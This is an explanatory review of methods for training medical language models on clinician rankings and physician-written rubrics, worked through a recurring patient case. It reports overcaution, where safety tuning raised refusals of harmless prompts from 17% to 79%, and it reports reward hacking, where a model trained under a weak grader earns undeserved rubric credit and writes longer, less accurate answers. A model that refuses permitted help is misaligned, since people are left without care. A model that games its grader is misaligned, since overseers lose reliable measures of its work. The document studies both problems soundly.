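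*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' votes with their safety scores in 5,168 medical comparisons. In each, the same clinician chose the better answer and scored both for safety. The chosen answer scored lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes and no higher in 46.0%, so about 42% were ties. The paper's title is harsher than these figures, because a tie may mean that both answers were safe. But a tied pair still counts in full during training, and it trains the model only on qualities other than harmlessness.

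Elhassan and colleagues also found that an answer's length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than its accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551). They call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since an incomplete answer may leave out an important warning. The true rate of contradictions may also be higher than 4.0%, because a clinician who likes an answer may give it a higher safety score. On the other hand, the Polaris nurses had instructions to put safety first, which may have kept their votes closer to their safety judgements. Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs, and all three agreed on only 55.2%.

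### Weights and margins

The simplest fix is to multiply the loss for each pair by a weight for the severity of the possible harm. Developers could borrow the weights from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice that weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. These values came from a search for weights that kept the ranking of the tested models stable, so they do not measure how patients would compare the harms.

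Weighting a pair's loss helps when the reward model can't fit every pair. It doesn't change the score gap implied by a 70–30 vote, because the weight multiplies the 30 mistaken votes as well as the 70 correct ones. A margin m, set larger for more dangerous errors, does widen the gap. The loss becomes −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m). At a gap of 2.94, the ordinary loss is only 0.05, so training barely widens the gap further. With m = 3, the loss is 0.72, and training continues to push the scores apart.

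SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, uses a margin and a safety label for each answer. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO swaps the preferred and rejected answers when only the rejected one is safe, and applies the margin whenever exactly one of the two is safe. In the comparisons by Elhassan and colleagues, the chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of votes and on accuracy in 2.1%, so swapping would affect at most about 6% of pairs. Most of any benefit would have to come from the margin. With a single safety label, a mild harm and a fatal one also count the same unless developers vary the margin by severity.

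*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) is a well-controlled test of severity weights in a medical model that chooses which questions to ask a patient before making a diagnosis, though it does not test clinicians' rankings. Two versions of the model had the same training inputs, starting point and stopping rule. One learned from a risk calculation that counted all diagnostic errors equally, and the other from a calculation that gave severe errors more weight. The weighted version was right in 93.1% of cases, compared with 91.3% for the unweighted version, and asked slightly fewer questions. Its score on the paper's measure of high-severity errors was 37% lower (0.0435, compared with 0.0690). The 95% confidence interval for the change in that score runs from −0.0441 to −0.0073, so the true benefit could be small. Each version was trained only once, and the interval does not account for variation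 between training runs.

Penalizing a model more for one kind of error usually leads it to make more of the opposite kind. *CRS-Triage* (2026) reports this trade-off in a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. With equal penalties for under-triage and over-triage, overall classification improved slightly, but under-triage rose above the full system's 9.6%. Heavier penalties for under-triage reduced it but sent more patients to unnecessarily urgent care. The researchers considered penalizing under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage a practical compromise.

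"Safety first" does not specify how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. If the number is five, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds one in six. If it is 50, the threshold is one in 51. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the unsafe default behaviour of one deployed triage tool to the lack of a stated priority between the two errors. On the paper's expanded set of cases, another model, GPT-5-mini, identified 42% of emergencies and referred 8% of the other cases. Stating the priority in plain language changed the behaviour of capable models without further training, so a developer can try this before collecting new rankings.

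Penalties can also go directly into the reward. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) subtracts 3.0 for contraindicated advice, 2.0 for invented facts and 1.5 for underestimating severity. To avoid penalizing one mistake twice, only the largest penalty counts within each of two groups of errors, so inventing a fact adds nothing to the penalty for contraindicated advice. The penalty for agreeing to an inappropriate personal request is 2.0, more than for underestimating how ill the patient is. That order may be justified in psychiatry, but a hospital would want to know who chose it.

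### A veto or a limit on harm

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to question simulated patients, uses a stricter reward. The reward is based on scores for eight qualities of each reply, including safety, accuracy and empathy. If safety falls below a threshold, the reward is −1 whatever the other scores are. Poor reasoning or accuracy gives −0.75, and only replies that pass these checks receive a weighted sum of all eight scores. Without the safety penalty, a reply with zero for safety and full marks on the other seven qualities would average 0.875, assuming equal weights and a scale from 0 to 1.

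*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) uses a similar veto in a model that teaches clinical reasoning, and calls it an absolute red line. In training, though, the veto is a large negative number, and applies only if the grader detects the danger. In Doctor-R1, the grader is another language model.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, scores safety separately from helpfulness. Judges mark which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. In Mary's case, a nurse might prefer C to B for its warmth but mark C as more harmful because it alerts nobody. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the average reward minus the drift penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit τ.

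In practice, the training maximises r − λ(c − τ), where r is the helpfulness score, c is the harm score and τ is the limit on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how the multiplier λ changes during training. It rises when the average harm score exceeds the limit, which penalises harm more heavily, and falls when the average is comfortably below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. This improves on a single score because a manager can set the limit on harm separately instead of hoping that the nurses' rankings imply the right one.

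However, the limit applies to the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping the cost of every possible answer below a limit is hard with neural networks, so developers limit the expected cost instead. With a limit of zero, a model could give 990 very safe answers with a cost of −0.1 each and ten dangerous ones with a cost of 9 each, and still pass. The total would be −9, which puts the average below zero. Some later methods require high confidence that the limit holds, or constrain the whole distribution of costs, but they still depend on a cost model that gives harmful answers a high cost.

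Training for safety can also make a model overcautious. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four models on synthetic medical prompts, about a quarter of them harmless and the rest harmful to varying degrees. They used DPO and a related method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Language models, not clinicians, judged the answers. After one round of DPO, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a medical model, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered with undue caution rose from 17% to 79%.

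A model that refused every prompt would score about 0.75 on this scale, so 0.81 is only slightly better than refusing everything. The other models changed less. Llama-8B, for example, went from 0.63 to 0.71. Many of the harmful prompts also concern deliberate misconduct, such as falsifying patient records, which has little to do with whether a model notices Mary's weight gain. Refusing to discuss her weight could itself harm her.

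### Average reward and rare harm

Suppose a model's ordinary answers score 0.70 before training, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and scores −1. After training, ordinary answers score 0.80, but ten in 10,000 are dangerous. The average reward has risen from 0.70 to just under 0.80, even though dangerous answers are ten times as common. A veto like Doctor-R1's stops good manners from making up for danger within one answer, but small improvements in thousands of other answers can still make up for it in the average.

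If scores can't exceed 1 and every dangerous answer scores −1, an average of 0.80 means that at most 10% of answers are dangerous. That limit is far too loose to reassure a hospital. Bradley-Terry scores have no maximum, so their average doesn't provide even that limit. And if the reward model gives a dangerous answer a high score, because the nurses overlooked the error or never saw one like it, a higher average may mean there are more such answers.

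In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) found that average results and results in rare cases diverged in simulations of medication refills, acute diagnosis and dose adjustment. A small medical model could ask for findings before choosing an action, with a penalty for each question. The reward came from a fixed formula rather than clinicians' rankings, so the researchers could compare the model with the best possible strategy. In one simulated emergency with abdominal pain, the best strategy collected four findings before starting treatment, while a model trained only on the value of its final action stopped after one.

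Training on final outcomes often raised the average reward while the model failed on rare high-risk cases. When a model had already learned to gather information carefully, further training of this kind made it ask fewer questions, and its average reward rose while its performance on high-risk cases fell. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty prevented the collapse on high-risk cases in the diagnostic task across three training runs. The held-out diagnostic set contained only two high-risk cases, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

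Murphy and Saenz also left a rare high-risk behaviour out of the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning did not reliably restore it, even when the model could still produce it by chance. Rankings have a similar weakness. If none of the model's four answers asks Mary whether only one leg is swollen, the nurse can't rank that question first. Under the Polaris rules, she would add the question only if she found all four answers unacceptable.

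## Training a model on physician-written rubrics

A physician who writes a rubric can ask for things that none of the model's answers contain. Before any model has replied to Mary, the physician can write the criterion "asks whether only one leg is swollen" and assign it points. A grader then checks every later answer for it. The points also show how much each part of an answer matters, which a ranking does not.

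### HealthBench

OpenAI published the best-known collection of medical rubrics, HealthBench, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, which OpenAI compiled with 262 physicians. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make a model fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model answers 40% of ordinary health questions badly.

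In HealthBench, the model being tested writes a single reply. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes the task as giving the best possible response "to the user's last message", and every model gets the same conversation up to that point. HealthBench can therefore reward a model for asking the user a good question, but it can't test what the model does with the answer.

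Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to things a good answer contains, negative points to faults. A grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no. Google Research found that yes/no criteria gave more consistent ratings than rating scales in its own health rubrics, though they required many more criteria. The score is

points of all the criteria the answer meets ÷ total of the positive points.

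A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with enough faults can score below zero. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for some facts about a child's ear infection to be written as a clinical note. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, added examination findings that the user had not mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and its answer scored −0.25.

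HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The benchmark covers three kinds of work that doctors bring to a chatbot: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric in three phases. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists scores of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for the GPT-5.4 base model.

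As of 21 October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 69.2%, ahead of two other Anthropic models with 66%. The best OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had 64.2%. These figures probably don't show which company's model is better. LLM Reference, another tracker, warns that OpenAI's launch score for an earlier model is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's own reports. OpenAI also chose the benchmark's cases partly because they were difficult for its own models, which would lower its scores relative to its rivals'.

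The published comparisons for the original HealthBench are older. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M2 had the highest overall score, 60.1%, just ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 59.8%. Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Yang and colleagues got 42.9% from GPT-5 by putting suitable criteria in its prompt. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Scores also depend on the grader. Users can change the grader's instructions in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a British government software library.

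### What OpenAI says about training

OpenAI's June 2026 account describes measurement in detail. The physicians describe ideal behaviour and point out where a response misses context or sounds too confident. They have reviewed 700,000 responses, an average of about 2,700 each, and OpenAI says one of them reviews a new response every few minutes.

At least three procedures would fit OpenAI's vaguer statement that this feedback shapes ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could score several candidate models and release the best one, without using the rubrics to change any model's parameters. They could find low-scoring conversations and collect better answers for fine-tuning. Or they could use the rubric score as a reward during training. The last procedure uses the physicians' work most directly, but it requires a separate set of rubrics for testing, and OpenAI does not say in its account whether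 it keeps one.

OpenAI says it won't train its models on doctors' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

### An emergency worth ten points

Suppose Mary tells a chatbot that her left leg has been swollen since yesterday and that she has suddenly become short of breath. A clot may have travelled from her leg to her lungs, which can be fatal. An invented rubric for this conversation could have five criteria:

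| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to seek emergency care now | 10 | no | yes |
| Explains that she may have a clot in her lungs | 5 | yes | no |
| Asks about recent operations, long journeys and earlier clots | 4 | yes | no |
| Suggests having her list of medicines ready | 3 | yes | no |
| Acknowledges that she is worried | 3 | yes | no |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

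Answer 1 is informative and kind, and suggests an appointment later in the week. Answer 2 reads "Call an ambulance now." The physician who wrote the rubric gave the emergency advice twice as many points as any other item, but answer 1, which omits that advice, scores 15/25 (0.60) and answer 2 scores 10/25 (0.40).

Giving the emergency advice more than 15 points would fix this case, but HealthBench's scale stops at 10. The physician would therefore have to reduce the other four criteria to a total of less than 10 points. In a rubric with ten criteria, the other nine would have to average less than about 1.1 points each. The dangerous answer would also still earn substantial credit under a heavier weight. Even if the emergency advice were worth 30 points, answer 1 would score 15/45, or 0.33.

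The physician could instead add a 10-point penalty for advising Mary to wait, which would lower Answer 1 to 5/25, or 0.20. However, an answer that explains the clot but doesn't say when to get help would avoid the penalty and keep its score of 0.60. The physician could prevent this by penalising the omission itself. If an answer gains 10 points for saying when to get help and loses 10 for leaving it out, the difference is 20 points, while the maximum stays at 25.

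The strictest fix is a must-pass criterion, which, like Doctor-R1's veto, gives zero to any answer without the emergency advice. Answer 2 keeps its 0.40, and an answer that meets all five criteria still scores 1. Most physicians would probably want this for Mary's message. But the whole score then depends on one yes/no decision by the grader, and somebody has to decide which conversations contain an emergency. If Mary had only the swollen leg, some doctors would send her to hospital and others would arrange a scan for the same day.

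### From a rubric score to a reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train a model on such scores. PPO usually needs a second network to predict the expected reward for a question. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average score of several answers to the same question.

The model first writes a group of answers, often eight. The grader marks each one against the rubric, and a program calculates its score, R. The program then works out each answer's advantage:

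A = (R − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the group has four answers to Mary's message: the two above, a complete answer that scores 1, and a poor one that meets only the two 3-point criteria and scores 0.24. The average score is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The advantages are 0.12 for answer 1, −0.49 for answer 2, 1.34 for the complete answer and −0.97 for the poor one.

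Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For each word fragment, the quantity to maximise is

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A),

where ρ is the fragment's new probability divided by its old one, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio within a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a fragment in a good answer has become 20% more likely, a further increase brings no benefit until the model has written a fresh group of answers. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF.

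In Mary's case, this step slightly reinforces the answer advising her to wait and suppresses the one advising her to call an ambulance. Every part of an answer receives the same advantage, so the advice to wait becomes more likely along with the clear explanation of the clot. With the must-pass rule, the scores are 0, 0.40, 1 and 0, and the advantages change to −0.74, 0.11, 1.38 and −0.74, so the step now slightly reinforces the ambulance answer and suppresses answer 1.

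Under the must-pass rule, however, if none of the answers contains the emergency advice, all of them score zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A softer rule could multiply a failing answer's score by, say, 0.3. Answer 1 would then score 0.18, still well below answer 2, and two failing answers could still have different scores.

The same arithmetic applies to any single criterion. Adding the question about Mary's legs to the rubric can affect training only if at least one answer in the group asks it.

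Dividing by the standard deviation undermines severity weights because it removes differences in seriousness between questions. Suppose seven of eight answers to one question score 0.92 and the eighth scores 0.90 because it lacks a greeting. On another question, seven score 0.92 and the eighth scores 0.10 because it misses a stroke. The eighth answer's advantage is −2.47 in both groups. The weights still determine which answer ranks highest within a group. Developers can leave the division out, but training steps are then less even.

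### What physicians' edits add

Writing a rubric for every training question takes physicians a lot of time, so developers often have a language model write the first draft. Lyu and colleagues tested what physicians' corrections add to such drafts. They began with the 7,034 pairs of answers to real medical questions that three physicians had each compared. For each pair, GPT-5.1 received the question, the two answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the result, and they repeated this until both agreed. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

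The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost about $15,000. That time averages just over five minutes per question, split between at least two people, which is quick for up to 20 medical criteria.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 5.2% to 21.2% with the machine drafts and to 22.9% with the edited rubrics. On the full HealthBench, it rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with the drafts and to 51.0% with the edited rubrics. The drafts added 16.0 points on the hard subset and 6.3 on the full benchmark, and the edits added another 1.7 and 4.1 points.

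On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, training on the draft rubrics raised the model's score from 66.1% to 85.3%, while training on the edited rubrics raised it to 81.7%. Lyu and colleagues credit the edits with making triage and escalation more consistent. This result does not support that claim, although the 3.6-point gap could be due to chance in a single training run.

GPT-5.1 was given the answer that the majority of physicians preferred, so its "machine" drafts already reflected the physicians' votes. The experiment measures the value of correcting a rubric's wording after physicians have chosen the better answer. Every version involved physicians, so the results don't show that they contributed little.

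### Criteria without a physician for each question

Editing rubrics doesn't scale well, so Lyu and colleagues condensed the 7,034 edited rubrics into 119 general principles. One principle, for symptoms that could be dangerous, is to use calm language, give steps in order of urgency and state clearly when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into criteria for 16,872 further questions. With these, the small model reached 27.2% on HealthBench Hard, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 15.0% to 33.4%.

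Yang and colleagues at the American health company Optum used a similar method with fewer criteria. They grouped HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks, such as writing notes and interpreting test results, by meaning and reduced them to 29 general ones. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average. An answer gets +1 for each good quality and −1 for each fault, and the reward is the average. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5% on health data tasks with the selected criteria and 5.1% with all 29, probably because many of the 29 were irrelevant to the question.

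No physician wrote or edited the criteria in *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model, from DeepSeek, kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts compared these criteria with criteria from a single model on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Each expert rated 99.3% of the criteria shared by all three models as clinically relevant. For the single-model criteria, the figures were 86.8% and 86.0%.

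ConRub-Med also changes the scoring. The grader marks each point correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), so a false statement scores lower than an omission. With the same criteria, this raised the score on HealthBench Hard from 32.7% to 36.4%. During training, groups of answers with the same score grew from 2.8% to 7.7% of all groups, mostly because every answer had full marks. To break these ties, the researchers had a second grader compare the answers in pairs, in both orders, and counted its choice only if the order made no difference. The score rose to 39.0%.

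| Version | Base model | Training questions | Source of the criteria | Result on HealthBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinAlign, drafts | Qwen3-4B | 7,034 | GPT-5.1, using physicians' votes | Hard: 5.2% → 21.2% | Lyu and colleagues |
| ClinAlign, edited | Qwen3-4B | 7,034 | the same drafts after physicians' edits | Hard: 5.2% → 22.9% | Lyu and colleagues |
| ClinAlign, principles | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7,034 + 16,872 | 119 principles | Hard: 15.0% → 33.4% | Lyu and colleagues |
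| Health-SCORE | Qwen3-8B | part of a set of 477 | 29 criteria from HealthBench | Health data: 34.5%, against 27.8% with one generic criterion | Yang and colleagues |
| ConRub-Med | Qwen3-4B | 5,166 | agreement of three models | Hard: 6.3% → 39.0% | Zhu and colleagues |

The rewards in Health-SCORE and ConRub-Med give every criterion equal weight, which makes the problem in Mary's case worse. With the five criteria above, answer 1 would score 0.80 and the ambulance answer 0.20. If ConRub-Med's grader marked the advice to wait as wrong, and not just as a missing warning, answer 1 would drop to 0.60 and still score well above the ambulance answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture severity. One of their criteria does include a small must-pass rule, under which any factual error fails the answer on that criterion, however complete it is. But with 11.5 criteria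 on average, that failure lowers the reward by only about 9% of the maximum.

The gains are also narrow. Zhu and colleagues tested their model on six medical benchmarks, and the average score rose from 46.0% to 51.8%, but HealthBench Hard accounts for about 94% of that rise. The model's score on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, rose only from 16.6% to 17.0%, and its score on questions about research abstracts fell from 76.4% to 71.8%. On HealthBench Hard, the model narrowly beat GPT-5 Mini (39.0% against 37.7%), which had helped write the rubrics used to train it. But GPT-5 Mini scored far higher on MedXpertQA, at 45.1%. The small model seems to have learned how to construct a good answer much more than it learned medicine, and it may also have learned to write answers that graders favor.

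### Training and testing on one benchmark

HealthBench is public, so a developer can train on some of its conversations and report results on the rest. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, which a model had written with the rubrics in view, and tested it on the other 2,000. Its score on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on the test questions showed no lasting improvement, so a company that reported only the training gain would be reporting memorisation.

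The main experiments used questions from outside HealthBench. There is still some overlap, because the principles and HealthBench make much the same distinctions between questions: how urgent they are, how expert the user is and whether more information would resolve the uncertainty.

The overlap in Health-SCORE is larger. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on different conversations from the same set of 477 health data tasks. Their 29 criteria also seem to come from the rubrics of all 477, including the test conversations. Experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, which the paper gives as 10% of the total. That implies about 5,000 assignments, close to the 5,009 criteria that 477 conversations would have at 10.5 each. The model never saw the test questions in training, but its reward probably contained a summary of how physicians would mark them. The paper also includes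 a test from China with different questions and rubrics, on which Health-SCORE again did better than the other rewards it was compared with.

ConRub-Med has the cleanest separation between training and test data of the three. A search for near-duplicates found no HealthBench Hard questions in its training data. However, all its comparisons between training methods use one training run per method.

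### How often physicians agree

Two physicians can disagree about whether an answer meets a rubric criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 such judgements, made by 186 physicians and published by OpenAI. Each case consists of a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. The rate was highest for criteria about asking for more context (30.0%) and lowest for criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). For emergency referrals, where a must-pass rule would matter most, it was 25.8%.

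The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians reach about 0.36. The analysis used 34 general criteria that physicians had already endorsed, so it measures only how consistently physicians applied them. Physicians may disagree more about criteria that one of them wrote for a single conversation.

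The grader, GPT-4.1, does about as well as a physician. Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 55% to 75%, depending on the theme, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. These percentages are lower than 77.5%, probably because they are macro F1 scores, which give the rarer verdict "not met" as much weight as "met". According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 equals or exceeds the average physician in five of the seven themes and is never in the bottom third. In training, however, a single grader can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas different physicians make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many answers. Many developers also train with a cheaper grader, which adds its own errors to GPT-4.1's. Lyu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which matched GPT-4.1 in 87.6% of 11,446 judgements.

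Borgohain and Mariathas removed seven physicians who were unusually strict or lenient, but the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, or on chance. Specialty made no detectable difference, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked.

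Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked details the user could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how a good answer should handle an open question in medicine, but fill in missing facts differently. If Mary's message doesn't say whether she is short of breath, one physician may assume she has a clot and another that her sock is too tight. Giving raters fuller cases is therefore more useful than looking for better raters, although missing information explained only 3.4% of the disagreement. Nobody in the study marked the same case twice, so we can't tell how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves.

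### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually settle disagreements between physicians by voting. Lyu and colleagues used the majority choice of three physicians for each pair of answers, which overruled a dissenting physician in about 3,150 pairs. The draft rubrics reflected only the majority's choice, not whether the vote was unanimous.

Suppose physicians are split 60 to 40 in favour of giving a healthy 58-year-old man a blood test for prostate cancer. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will favour the test with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%, and oppose it otherwise. Either way, the rubric may award points for one recommendation, and the model learns to give it with confidence. An answer that explains both positions and asks what the man would do with the result might earn nothing. The panel could avoid this by adding a criterion for explaining the disagreement,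 but a vote on which answer is better won't show that one is needed.

Requiring physicians to agree on criteria makes grading more dependable but excludes points that only a specialist would raise. AiNews reports that HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations, includes a criterion only if a majority of physicians agreed on it. ConRub-Med has a stricter rule, which keeps a criterion only if all three of its models propose it. If each model independently proposes a routine criterion 95% of the time, it survives in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for an unusual criterion that each proposes half the time. Asking Mary which leg is swollen could easily be one of the unusual criteria, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can exclude useful ones.

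Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the physicians' verdicts instead of reducing them to one. In training, a response could then get 6.7 points on a 10-point criterion if two of three physicians considered it met. This is a sensible compromise for matters of taste, but it may be too lenient when a response could be dangerous, since the one physician who objected may be the only one who noticed the problem.

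Suppose each physician spots a dangerous answer 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If a panel of three rejects answers by majority vote, it catches 78% of the dangerous answers and rejects 3% of the safe ones. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, the panel catches 97% of the dangerous answers but also rejects 27% of the safe ones. A developer could let one objection decide for criteria about emergencies and drug doses, require a majority for everything else, and have a fourth physician review the disputed cases before they enter training.

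## How a model can score well without giving better advice

Even if physicians agreed on every criterion in Mary's rubric, training would still reward whatever the grader credits. Over thousands of attempts, a model can come across answers that earn points without helping her. This is called reward hacking, and the model doesn't have to intend it. Sometimes the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and sometimes the answer meets the criteria but gets worse in ways they don't cover.

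### Undeserved credit under two graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately. The study was done at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions. Language models wrote the rubrics, so the study tests the training method, not physicians' criteria.

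Two copies of the model were trained in the same way, except that one learned from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%. The weak grader gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its judgements, and the strong grader in 4.8%.

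Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the model's answers to 300 test questions and listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = points for newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ points for all newly credited criteria.

Suppose an answer to Mary newly earns 10 points for emergency advice and 5 for explaining the clot. If every judge on the panel rejects the 10 points and at least one accepts the 5, then 10 of the 15 new points count as rejected, a rate of 67%.

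During training, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak grader, so using a somewhat larger model did not prevent it.

The rate could have risen without the model getting better at fooling the grader. If 100 new credits include 39 false ones, and a later batch has 39 false credits but only 21 real ones, the rate goes from 39% to 65% because there were fewer real improvements. But the weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so undeserved points were accumulating, and a company that watched only its own grader would have mistaken them for steady progress.

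The researchers also tested both models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | HealthBench, weak grader in training | HealthBench, strong grader in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The model with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained, or about 19%. (The paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its table.) The model with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

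### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits from the medical runs and two similar science runs. Three kinds of error were about equally common, and Mary's case can illustrate each.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. If a criterion requires the answer to tell Mary both to call an ambulance and not to drive herself, a grader making this error passes an answer that only tells her not to drive.

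In another 34.6%, the grader treated an unstated point as stated. For example, a criterion might require the answer to tell Mary to report her weight gain today. If the answer says only that heart-failure teams take sudden weight gain seriously, the grader may infer the instruction. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls high scores for missing information "vacuous credit" and addresses the problem in medical tasks by explicitly checking for the required information.

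In the remaining 29.4%, the grader gave credit for mentioning a related topic when the answer missed the required point. For example, the criterion might require a warning that ibuprofen can worsen heart failure, while the answer warns only that it can irritate the stomach.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. Both had instructions to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, except in lists introduced by "such as" or "including", where one example was enough. A physician who writes "lists warning signs, including chest pain and breathlessness" may want both, but an answer that mentions only chest pain would pass. Splitting the criterion in two solves that problem, but an answer that mentions only one of the signs still gets half the points.

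### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the model trained under the strong grader with the original model on 500 medical questions. The three panel judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and concision from 5.71 to 2.80. Relevance fell by about a point, and safety fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61.

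The likely reason is that these rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. An extra sentence can earn a point, and often no criterion penalises a mistake in it.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate concision and pay special attention to factual errors, which may have counted against long answers. The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench conversations, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24, safety hardly changed, and these judges preferred the original in about 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Still, they saw no improvement overall, even though the model's HealthBench score had risen by about ten points.

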